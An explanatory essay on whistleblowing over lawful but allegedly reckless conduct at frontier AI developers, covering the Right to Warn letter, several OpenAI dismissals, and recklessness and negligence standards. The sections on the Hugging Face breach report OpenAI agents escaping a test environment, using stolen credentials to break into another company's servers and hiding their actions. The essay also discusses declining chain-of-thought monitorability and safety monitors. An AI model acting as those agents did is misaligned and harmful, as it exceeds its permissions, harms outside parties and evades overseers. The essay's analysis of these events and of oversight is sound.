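# Whistleblowing about lawful but allegedly reckless conduct at AI developers

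## What it means to blow the whistle when no law has been broken

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who discloses information about an organisation's conduct to someone who may be able to act on it. The familiar cases involve crime or fraud. In 2015, for example, Tyler Shultz, an employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, told a state regulator that the firm was deceiving regulators and investors about how well its products worked. Insiders at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, often complain instead that managers tested a model too little, secured it too weakly or released it too soon. In these cases they cannot name a law that the managers broke, and the managers may have heard the argument and rejected it. It is harder here than in the Theranos case to say whether an insider's judgment justifies disclosing company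 information, and what protects the person who discloses it, because few people would defend deceiving a regulator.

### The parts of the definition

*Organizational Dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gave what became the standard academic definition of whistleblowing. It defines whistleblowers as present or former members of an organisation who disclose "illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices" under their employer's control to people or bodies that may be able to act. The discloser lacks the authority to stop the practice, as when an engineer who objects to a launch date has to persuade someone who can move it, such as the chief executive.

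The entry on whistleblowing in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics* adds two conditions that matter for AI companies. The first is that the information is not already public. An engineer who reveals that the company skipped a particular test would meet this condition, but one who resigns and publishes only an opinion that AI is dangerous would not. The second is that the discloser means to get the problem solved, which separates a whistleblower from an employee who sells secrets to a competitor. A resentful employee can meet this condition if they also want the problem solved.

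Scholars disagree about whether complaints made inside an organisation count as whistleblowing. Some count only disclosures to outsiders, such as a regulator or a newspaper. Others, as Near and Miceli report, include internal complaints made to someone other than the immediate supervisor. The wider usage suits AI companies better because a board of directors, unlike a journalist, can delay a model.

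The word "illegitimate" causes the most difficulty. Near and Miceli follow the sociologist Max Weber in treating an organisation's actions as legitimate when its members and the surrounding society accept its authority to take them. They conclude that employees who try to change legitimate actions merely because they dislike them are engaged in some other form of dissent. This seems to exclude many warnings about AI. But Near and Miceli also hold that illegitimacy depends on the whistleblower's judgment, and that the two sides may disagree because they apply different decision rules or have different information. Defining whistleblowing by the disclosure alone, without requiring wrongdoing, leaves this dispute open. Anyone whose theory requires wrongdoing then has to argue for that requirement.

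### What a frontier developer decides for itself

Before releasing a model, a developer's staff run evaluations, which test what the model can do and how easily users can get round its safeguards. Managers decide how many weeks the evaluations last, which dangers they cover and what result would stop the launch. They also decide how to protect the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Finally, they decide when to release the model to the public and when to start using it inside the company, which usually happens earlier. A model used only inside the company can still put outsiders at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of another company,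 Hugging Face.

American law sets few safety requirements for AI developers. Bullock and Arnold observed in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that safety evaluations before release, outside audits and incident reporting were mostly not mandatory in the United States. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), but such requirements do not set how long a company must test.

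The federal government has relied on promises. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". It lets developers give security agencies early access to their models but gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In September six companies signed safety commitments, which a headline described only as morally binding (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The commitments were given deadlines in December. Each company is to form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place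 a month later, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) describe three federal proposals, none of them enacted, that would let the government block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require a licence before release, which they say would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If they are right, developers may already be waiting in practice for an approval that the order does not require. An insider who learned that a company had released a model without waiting for approval would have a serious fact to report, but would struggle to name a law the company had broken.

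Outsiders see only part of what goes on inside AI developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on public transparency. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. The report also found it unclear whether leading developers used several known protections for model weights, including controls on which employees have access. Those who know how a company used its discretion are therefore mostly people who work there.

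### One shortened test, three complaints

Suppose a developer has scheduled six weeks of evaluation for a new model. After a rival releases a strong product, managers cut the evaluation to two weeks and release the model early. An evaluator believes the four lost weeks included the most important tests, which would have checked whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. Facts unrelated to the power grid determine what she can properly complain about.

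If a statute required the company to tell a state agency truthfully how it tested the model, and the company reported six weeks of testing when it had done two, the evaluator could assert that her employer broke the law. The statute, the report and the testing logs would provide the evidence to settle the matter. Lawyers might argue over what the managers knew, but a court would eventually decide. She would be asking for enforcement, such as a corrected report and perhaps a fine. Her complaint would have little to do with danger, because the report would be just as false if the model were harmless, and she would have no legal complaint if the company had accurately reported two weeks.

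Suppose instead that there was no false report, but the company had promised six weeks of testing before every release in its safety framework, the published document that sets out which risks a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. The evaluator says the company broke that promise. Checking her claim requires the dates of the tests and the text of the framework, including any clause that lets managers shorten testing. She asks the company to keep the promise or withdraw it openly, so that customers and officials stop relying on it. Bommasani and colleagues point out that releasing a model against the company's own safety policy may violate no existing law, although a statute requiring developers to follow their frameworks would make her complaint a legal one as well. The December pledges are promises of this kind. A signatory that has no external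 auditor on 1 January 2027 will have broken a public commitment, but the pledge alone does not make that illegal.

An evaluator who makes this complaint doesn't have to persuade anyone that six weeks was the right length, because the company chose that number. But a company can avoid the complaint by promising less.

Suppose, finally, that there was no promise and no false report. The framework commits the company to "appropriate" testing, and the managers considered two weeks appropriate. They may have reasoned that those two weeks had turned up nothing alarming, that earlier models had behaved well, and that engineers could watch for misuse after release and withdraw the model if necessary. The evaluator claims that their judgment was lawful but dangerous, because it exposed people outside the company to a risk that an earlier launch did not justify. In its strongest form, her claim is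 that the managers were reckless, meaning that they knew of a substantial risk and disregarded it without justification.

No single document can show whether the decision was reckless. That depends on what the missing tests were likely to reveal, how much harm an undetected ability could do, how well the safeguards worked, and what information the managers had when they decided. Even the outcome is poor evidence, because managers can be lucky after a reckless decision or unlucky after a sensible one. The remedy is also different. In the other complaints, the whistleblower asks only that the company obey a rule or keep its word, whereas the evaluator wants a different decision or a different person to make it. She wants the company to run the remaining tests, withhold the model until they are done, or at least get a second opinion from someone with no stake in the launch date.

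How Near and Miceli's distinction applies here depends on the evaluator's objection. If she thinks only that three weeks would have been wiser than two, she has a policy disagreement, which is a dispute over how managers should have used a discretion that everyone agrees they have. If she thinks no company is entitled to risk a power grid on two weeks' evidence, she denies that the decision was theirs to make in that way, which is an allegation of illegitimacy even though it doesn't involve the law. Her managers will call it a policy disagreement, and the facts of the test period do not by themselves show who is right.

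Real cases will often mix the complaints. Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example in which a routine evaluation shows that a new model can, with some coaxing, plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own employees think are easy to evade, releases the model and misrepresents the test results in public. Bullock and Arnold consider the illegality of this "at the very least highly uncertain". But much of what looks unlawful in their example is the misrepresentation. If the company had published the results honestly and released the model anyway, the danger would have been the same, and the argument that it had broken the law would have been even weaker.

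### The Right to Warn letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a letter published on 4 June 2024, was the first prominent statement of the problem in AI. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, including Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo. Six withheld their names, including all four current OpenAI employees. Three eminent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

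The signers argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about what their systems can do and how adequate their safeguards are, have only weak obligations to share it with governments, and have financial reasons to avoid oversight. That left employees as some of the few people able to hold the companies to account, but broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking to anyone except the companies. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity", they wrote, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

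They made four requests of the companies. A company should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with pay employees have already earned. It should provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent expert body. It should let staff raise concerns with those bodies and with the public, provided they protect trade secrets. And it should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. On this last request, the signers accepted that employees should first try an adequate anonymous route once one existed, but said they should remain free to go to the public until then.

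In the letter, the signers asked for broad permission to speak. They presented no test result and did not accuse any company of a particular reckless release. All four requests use the phrase "risk-related", which covers the evaluator's complaint in every version of the shortened test, including the one that broke no law or promise. It would also cover a minor worry about a small risk. The signers did not say how grave a danger must be, or how well supported, before an employee may publish confidential information about it. According to TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*, OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate and already had an anonymous hotline.

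### Retaliation, at-will employment and reasonable belief

Retaliation is dismissal, demotion, loss of pay or other punishment for a disclosure. A disclosure is protected if the law forbids the employer to retaliate for it. At AI companies, much of an employee's pay may consist of shares, so the employer can still threaten them with a financial loss after they leave. According to Bullock and Arnold, news broke weeks before the letter appeared that OpenAI had been pressing departing staff to accept sweeping bans on criticism and disclosure or lose shares they had already earned. The company apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

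How much a discloser needs that protection depends on the default rule for dismissal. Most American employees work at will, so their employer may dismiss them for any reason except those the law specifically excludes, such as their religion or refusal to commit a crime. Most European employees, once past a probationary period, have something closer to just-cause protection, meaning the employer needs an accepted reason, such as poor performance. An American evaluator dismissed for reporting the two-week test therefore has to find an exception that covers her, or the dismissal stands.

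Lawyers who commented on the 2024 letter differed about how easy that would be. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, told TechTarget that about 45 states recognise a public policy exception, and that it should cover an employee developing AI who has a valid concern about a catastrophe. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, thought the same employee would have little federal protection unless the concern fell under an existing statute, such as one against defrauding investors. Their views are compatible, because Kohn was speaking of state law and Rapp of federal law, but that would do little to reassure an employee deciding whether to speak.

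Laws that protect disclosures commonly require only a reasonable belief. A discloser who is mistaken is still protected if a reasonable person with the same facts could have believed the same thing. If the evaluator reports a false filing to the state agency, and it emerges that a colleague had corrected the filing the night before, she is still protected because her belief was reasonable given what she knew. Without such a rule, only people with complete proof could safely speak, and insiders seldom have that. Meeting the standard does not show that the managers were wrong, because two reasonable people can look at the same two weeks of results and reach opposite views of the risk.

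Whether the standard helps, though, depends on what the belief has to be about. A statute that protects a reasonable belief that the company broke the law does not help the evaluator with no false filing to point to, because she does not believe that anyone broke the law, however good her grounds for fearing an attack on the grid. The standard can help her only under a law that protects reasonable beliefs about danger. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has for decades protected warnings of a "substantial and specific" danger, but only for government employees, and most people who test frontier models work for private companies.

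## What AI insiders have disclosed since 2024, and whether any law was at issue

Since 2024, several people at frontier developers, most of them at OpenAI, have objected to how their employer tested, secured or released its models. They seldom accused the company of breaking a law. In the cases that ended in dismissal, the company alleged that the insider had broken a rule, usually one about confidential information.

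### A security memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was meant to find ways to control a future AI far more capable than people. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, summarises a long interview in which Aschenbrenner described how he lost his job. He said he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from spies, especially the Chinese Communist Party's. He shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

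OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relays a report in The Information, attributes the dismissal to an alleged leak of confidential information and mentions a recent power struggle. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI dismissed Pavel Izmailov, who had also spent time on the safety team, over the same allegation.

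Aschenbrenner says the supposed leak was a brainstorming document he had shown to outside researchers six months earlier. He also says OpenAI told him that it was firing him, rather than just warning him, because of the security memo. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

Nobody in this dispute seems to have thought that weak security was illegal. A foreign spy who copied the weights would have committed a crime, but how much to spend on preventing that was up to OpenAI. Aschenbrenner's memo was a warning about a lawful decision, and he sent it to the board, the one body that could overrule the managers. That makes him a whistleblower under the wider definition, which includes internal complaints. His grievance is about the memo, but OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was a separate document that he had shown to outsiders.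 A person could believe OpenAI about the leak and still think that it would have treated him more gently if he had never written to the board.

### Resignations and an opposed launch

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI the same year. He told Fortune (2024) that the company was "fairly close" to artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but was not ready for what that would involve. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had gained influence over what the company considered fit to publish. His doubts began before November 2023, when the board fired Altman and soon rehired him. Three safety-focused board members lost their seats in that episode, which Kokotajlo said more or less confirmed his doubts. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request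 for comment.

A company breaks no law by discouraging its researchers from publishing. Kokotajlo questioned whether OpenAI was fit to do what it was trying to do, which no single document could prove or refute. He had already signed the Right to Warn letter in June 2024. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the letter's signers called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The objection is partly fair, because readers cannot weigh an accusation without facts. But the signers complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from giving such facts, so the lack of detail is poor evidence that they had none.

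In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive in charge of product policy, who had opposed the launch of an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. OpenAI gives another reason for the dismissal, which she denies, and told The Wall Street Journal that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Selling erotic text to adults is generally lawful. Arguing against a launch also appears to have been part of her job, and an executive who loses such an argument has not yet disclosed anything. If OpenAI did dismiss her for it, the company punished dissent before any whistleblowing had occurred.

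Two researchers resigned in February and publicly explained why. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT, arguing in a New York Times essay that they would give the company reasons to exploit what users had told it. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that people there were under constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. Neither accused an employer of a crime. Hitzig objected to a business model that most of the internet uses, and OpenAI had announced the advertisements itself, so her objection did not depend on secret facts.

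Jacob Coxon's resignation in September drew the most attention. He had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the resignation letter he posted on X had more than 100 million views within days and led three senators with very different views of AI to back the same bill. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that lawmakers called for new rules after he said publicly that he feared the technology would escape human control. In Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), a House Democrat said Congress should "act with urgency". Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council in October. The council's Speaker, Julie Menin, had invited him after urging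 "AI whistleblowers" to come forward, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

It is doubtful that Coxon was a whistleblower. The press described his subject as the race to build ever more powerful AI, which he thought could end with people losing control of the AI. Every frontier developer takes part in that race, and most of them say so. If whistleblowing requires information that is not already public, he was a whistleblower only to the extent that he revealed something about Anthropic that outsiders did not know. Otherwise he was giving an opinion, and his years inside two companies were a reason to take it seriously. The reaction in Congress shows that such an opinion can have more effect than most disclosures of fact, but it does not show that he was right.

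Employees could also say that AI was moving too fast without resigning. In July more than a thousand staff at leading AI companies, including 394 at OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Some executives have called for a slowdown too. An employee who takes this view has an ordinary policy disagreement, and the number of signatures suggests that many staff thought they could express it openly, at least in July.

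### The warning before the Hugging Face breach

The employees signed that letter after an accident. In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to get information they needed for a task. The breach was the most serious of several incidents that summer. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into more than one company, communicated with each other without authorisation and tried to hide what they had done. The breach was also one of the reasons Coxon resigned.

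Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, takes this account from a letter by members of Congress, who cite The New York Times. OpenAI had written to one of those members about the incidents on 31 August and, according to the lawmakers, left out the warnings.

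Of the recent cases, this one most resembles that of the evaluator with the shortened test. The employees identified a specific gap in a procedure and told people with the power to close it, whose answer was about the schedule. American law largely lets developers decide how closely to monitor a model in testing, so the employees had no violation to report. If the account is accurate, the executives had been told about the gap, which matters for a charge of recklessness. But they may have known that monitoring was thin without knowing that agents might break into another company, and third-hand reports do not show how precisely the employees described the danger or what else the executives weighed.

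A later test by OpenAI is better evidence about the executives' decision than the breach itself. Constantin reports that OpenAI said in October that its new monitors had flagged the Hugging Face breach more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the events. The replay probably makes the new system look better than it is, because engineers who build a monitor after an accident know what to look for. Even so, it suggests that what the two employees had asked for was feasible and might have given OpenAI more than a day to stop the agents.

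OpenAI's conduct after the breach also drew complaints. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, points out that the company disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced it. OpenAI also kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. The three writers help AI whistleblowers and argue as advocates, but these complaints are about when OpenAI disclosed incidents, and Altman conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

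### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI brought in researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI, and from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, to examine internal records of the breach. METR's detailed report, published in late August, describes the investigation as "brief". Many people in the field then asked for evaluators to have wider access. On 12 September Altman said that OpenAI would expand access, following Anthropic, and Koch quotes him calling "employee-like access" for evaluators "a great idea". At the end of the month OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which included a commitment to work with an external auditor.

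By Koch's chronology, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff two days later. Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, and OpenAI told CBS News that the three had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

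By their accounts, OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and would not specify what he had said or when. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote. A security guard took his badge and walked him out. Balesni says he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as a hint that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any. Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email.

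On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. The letter goes through the allegations they had heard about. They write that Korbak had tried to follow the company's policies on dealing with outsiders as they then stood, but that the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was still developing those policies during it. Balesni had been trying to get several companies to agree on commitments about keeping models monitorable, which required talking to people at other organisations. He discussed the work with board members and senior executives, kept his own managers informed, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

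Wang's case did not involve evaluators. OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. The executive's messages arrived mixed in with her own. Also according to the letter, when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

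The three also deny two things that OpenAI had not publicly accused them of. The first is being the source for a 1 September article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's newest model, Astra, that might make the model harder to monitor. They say they had no motive to be the source, because the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. The second concerns a rumour that someone had shared a memo to the board. They write that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they had had no chance to answer it.

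In the rest of the letter, Korbak and his colleagues ask OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company, not to use the dismissals as a pretext for cutting off METR, and to say clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also make a request about what researchers call chain-of-thought monitorability. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and a person or another program can read this text for signs that the model is planning something it should not. That works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing, and the three write that it is getting less reliable. They argue that no developer should adopt designs that weaken it further as long as developers depend on such monitoring for safety.

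This allegation is almost purely about lawful but reckless conduct, because OpenAI had hidden very little. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said publicly that monitorability was "trending in a negative direction" and that he wanted to prevent a race towards models nobody could monitor. According to Koch, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after one such statement and acknowledged in an accompanying technical document that the model was harder to monitor. The company and its critics therefore agreed that monitorability was declining and that this was bad, but they disagreed about whether it was bad enough to hold back a model. No law forbids releasing a model that is harder to monitor than the last one, and the letter does not claim that OpenAI broke any law. The three do not ask for their jobs back or for money.

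### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes a post in which the company said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the same statement, ABC News reported, OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It did not say what information they had mishandled. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns.

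Constantin reported later that month that OpenAI had dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, with disappearing messages turned on. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) adds that OpenAI suspected them of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The three deny any wrongdoing. OpenAI had some reason to worry about leaks at the time, since police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

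The chats are inconclusive. An employer can reasonably be suspicious when an employee talks to an outsider on an app that erases the messages, particularly if the employee knows about unreleased models. But many people who work on sensitive subjects use disappearing messages out of habit, and OpenAI had itself let Greenblatt's organisation in to study the breach. It is not publicly known whether the chats were related to that study. The three also lost messages they might have used to show that they had shared nothing confidential.

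OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for a safety concern, while Korbak and Balesni say it punished them for how they dealt with outside safety organisations. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI objected strongly to how freely the researchers talked but not to what they believed. In that case the dispute is about what information OpenAI allowed staff to share, whether it had set that limit before the researchers exceeded it, and whether it applied the same limit to staff who did not work on safety. The written policies, their dates and the investigation's findings would do much to answer these questions, but OpenAI has published no findings about any individual. Its claim that the policies were "clear" is hard to reconcile with the letter's description of rules that OpenAI was making up as the investigation went along, and outsiders do not yet have the evidence to determine which is accurate.

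Balesni called the stated reasons a pretext and thinks OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests. The timing gives this some support, because OpenAI removed METR's main technical contact within three weeks of promising evaluators more access. But a company that plans to open its records to outsiders also has more reason to control who passes what to them, and OpenAI says it still intends to bring the evaluators in. Wang's dismissal also fits badly with the theory that the firings were about evaluators, unless the email was an excuse to fire someone OpenAI disliked for other reasons. One possible reason is that she had coined the word "pacing" for the slowdown that the July letter called for, though this is not evidence that OpenAI fired her for it.

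Whoever is right, employees who see a colleague escorted out for reasons the company will not put in writing cannot tell what he did or how to avoid doing the same. Wang concluded that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next". OpenAI would say that employees who follow its policies have nothing to fear, but to reassure them it would have to explain what the policies forbid, as the three asked it to do.

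On 29 October, in the letter that Constantin describes, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They asked for a promise because members of Congress cannot order a private company to rehire anyone. They also sent him 11 sets of questions to answer by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom, why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else who had raised concerns or talked to safety groups or oversight bodies. They also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight existed, although according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a pause in training and evaluation had ended on 1 October.

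### Subjects, acts and unsettled law

The insiders objected to several different things. Aschenbrenner wrote about security. The two employees who warned of the monitoring gap were concerned with testing, as were Korbak, Balesni and Wang in their writing on monitorability. Kokotajlo, Coxon and the signatories of the July letter were worried about the pace of AI development. Beiermeister and Hitzig objected to what the company was selling. Complaints about testing and security tend to be the easiest to check, because an investigator can ask whether a monitor was running or who had access to the weights. A complaint about pace is a judgment about where the industry is heading, which is hard to confirm from an insider's files.

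How an employer can respond depends at least as much on what the insiders did about their concerns. Those who resigned and criticized the company publicly had already given up their salaries, and they mostly published opinions rather than documents. Those who wrote a memo or warned an executive kept everything inside the company. Others were accused of passing confidential information to outsiders, which is the reason OpenAI gave for dismissing safety staff in 2024 and again in 2026. Every safety researcher it dismissed for that reason who has spoken publicly about it denies the charge or says the material was harmless. These cases therefore include no undisputed example of an insider deliberately giving outsiders secret evidence of danger and defending that decision, which is the act that the ethics and law of whistleblowing are mostly about.

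In some of these cases it was also unclear whether the conduct was lawful. The Hugging Face breach is the clearest example. A person who used stolen credentials to enter another company's servers would very likely be committing a crime. But American computer-crime law punishes intentional access, and nobody has suggested that OpenAI's managers intended their agents to attack Hugging Face. Courts have barely begun to consider whether a company is legally responsible for a break-in by software that it built and failed to contain, but did not tell to break in. The two employees who warned about poor monitoring could not have known the answer. The poor monitoring was lawful, but it led to an act that may not have been. It was also unclear whether OpenAI could lawfully keep another incident to itself for weeks. An insider who knew about it would have needed a lawyer to find out whether a reporting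 duty applied, in which country, and from what date.

Who counts as a whistleblower is also unsettled. The House Democrats called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers", and CBS News used the word for Coxon. Korbak and colleagues never use it in their own letter. They present themselves as employees who did their jobs within the norms of the time. They have a practical reason to do so, because claiming to have blown the whistle on OpenAI would mean saying that they disclosed something, which is what OpenAI accuses them of.

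## Telling recklessness from ordinary disagreement

Managers whose staff object to a launch can usually reply that they considered the same risk and judged it differently. The executives who heard the warning about poor monitoring at OpenAI could give this reply, as could the managers who cut the evaluator's test from six weeks to two. An insider who calls them reckless, but can't point to a false filing or broken promise, is claiming more than a difference in judgment. American criminal law carefully defines what she would have to show.

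### The elements of recklessness

The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that many American states have drawn on for their criminal laws, defines recklessness in section 2.02(2)(c). A person is reckless if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and if disregarding it is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. The Code uses this definition to grade crimes such as manslaughter, and skipping a test is not a crime. But an insider can still use the definition to divide an accusation that people often make loosely into claims she can check one at a time.

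The word "consciously" means that the managers must have been aware of the risk, not just that they should have been. They need not have expected any harm, since a person who is practically certain that his conduct will cause a result acts "knowingly", which is a more serious state of mind under the Code. The evaluator therefore has to show that her managers knew the missing tests might have revealed an ability to help with an attack on the power grid, but not that they thought such an attack was likely. Lawyers dispute how much a reckless person must be aware of, and a manager who knew only that "some cyber tests" were outstanding would be a borderline case.

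The Code gives no percentage for a "substantial" risk. It refers to both the nature and the degree of the risk, so the size of the possible harm presumably counts as well as its likelihood. Few people would worry about a one-in-two-hundred chance of scratching a car, but many would worry about the same chance of blacking out a region.

A person with a proper purpose may take even a substantial risk without being reckless. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state law modelled on the Code, quotes the Code's chief drafter on this point. A surgeon, for example, may perform a dangerous operation on a patient who has no safer chance. The evaluator's managers would say they had proper purposes too, such as giving customers a useful product and keeping the company in business. But the surgeon's patient, who bears the risk, also stands to gain from the operation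 and has normally agreed to it. According to the commentary, nobody can define precisely which risks the law forbids people to ignore.

Taking an unjustified risk is reckless only if it was a gross departure from proper conduct, given what the managers knew at the time. This requirement excludes most policy disagreements. If a careful executive with the same information might have launched the model, launching it was not reckless, even if it was a mistake. American courts use a similar idea when they ask whether a government decision was debatable among reasonable people.

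### Negligence and the Hand test

In an ordinary civil lawsuit, negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, and people can be negligent about a danger they were unaware of. If the evaluator's managers never asked what the cancelled tests were for, they may have been negligent, but it would be hard to call them reckless.

The best-known attempt to say how much care is reasonable comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944, a tug's crew rearranged mooring lines in New York Harbor, and six barges broke loose. One of them, the Anna C, struck a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Two nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had gone ashore, so nobody noticed the leak and she sank with her cargo. The judge, Learned Hand (1947), had to decide whether her owner was partly to blame for leaving her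 unattended. He wrote that an owner is liable for omitting a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability that the barge will break away, P, times the loss if she does, L.

Hand put no numbers into the formula. He decided only that it was fair to require an attendant during daylight working hours in a crowded wartime harbour. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that courts seldom mention the test and that it almost never explains their decisions, which depend on the rights of the people involved and their relationships to each other. By Wright's count, Hand mentioned it in only eleven opinions in five decades as a federal judge. The formula is still useful here because it shows exactly what two people disagree about when they dispute a precaution.

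### A four-week delay in numbers

Suppose that restoring the four lost weeks of testing would cost the developer $40 million and that an attack on the grid would cause $10 billion of damage. Testing would not remove the danger entirely, so P is the amount by which it would lower the chance of an attack. PL equals the $40 million burden if testing lowers that chance by 0.4 percentage points. If testing lowers it by 0.5 points, PL is $50 million and the company has a duty to the public to delay the launch. If testing lowers it by only 0.3 points, PL is $30 million and the company may launch.

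Two competent people could easily hold these two estimates. The estimates differ by two chances in a thousand, for an event that has never happened, involving a model that nobody outside the company has used. Neither person can show the other to be wrong. If the evaluator believes the probability is 0.5 percent and her manager believes it is 0.3 percent, both can apply the Hand test correctly and reach opposite verdicts, so her calculation cannot prove that he was negligent, let alone reckless.

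The other two quantities are also open to dispute. If the damage would be $15 billion, the manager's own estimate of 0.3 points gives a PL of $45 million, and the company should wait. If the delay would let a rival take customers for good, B may be far more than $40 million. The company pays for the delay, but strangers would suffer most of the damage from an attack, so even honest managers have a reason to estimate B high and L low.

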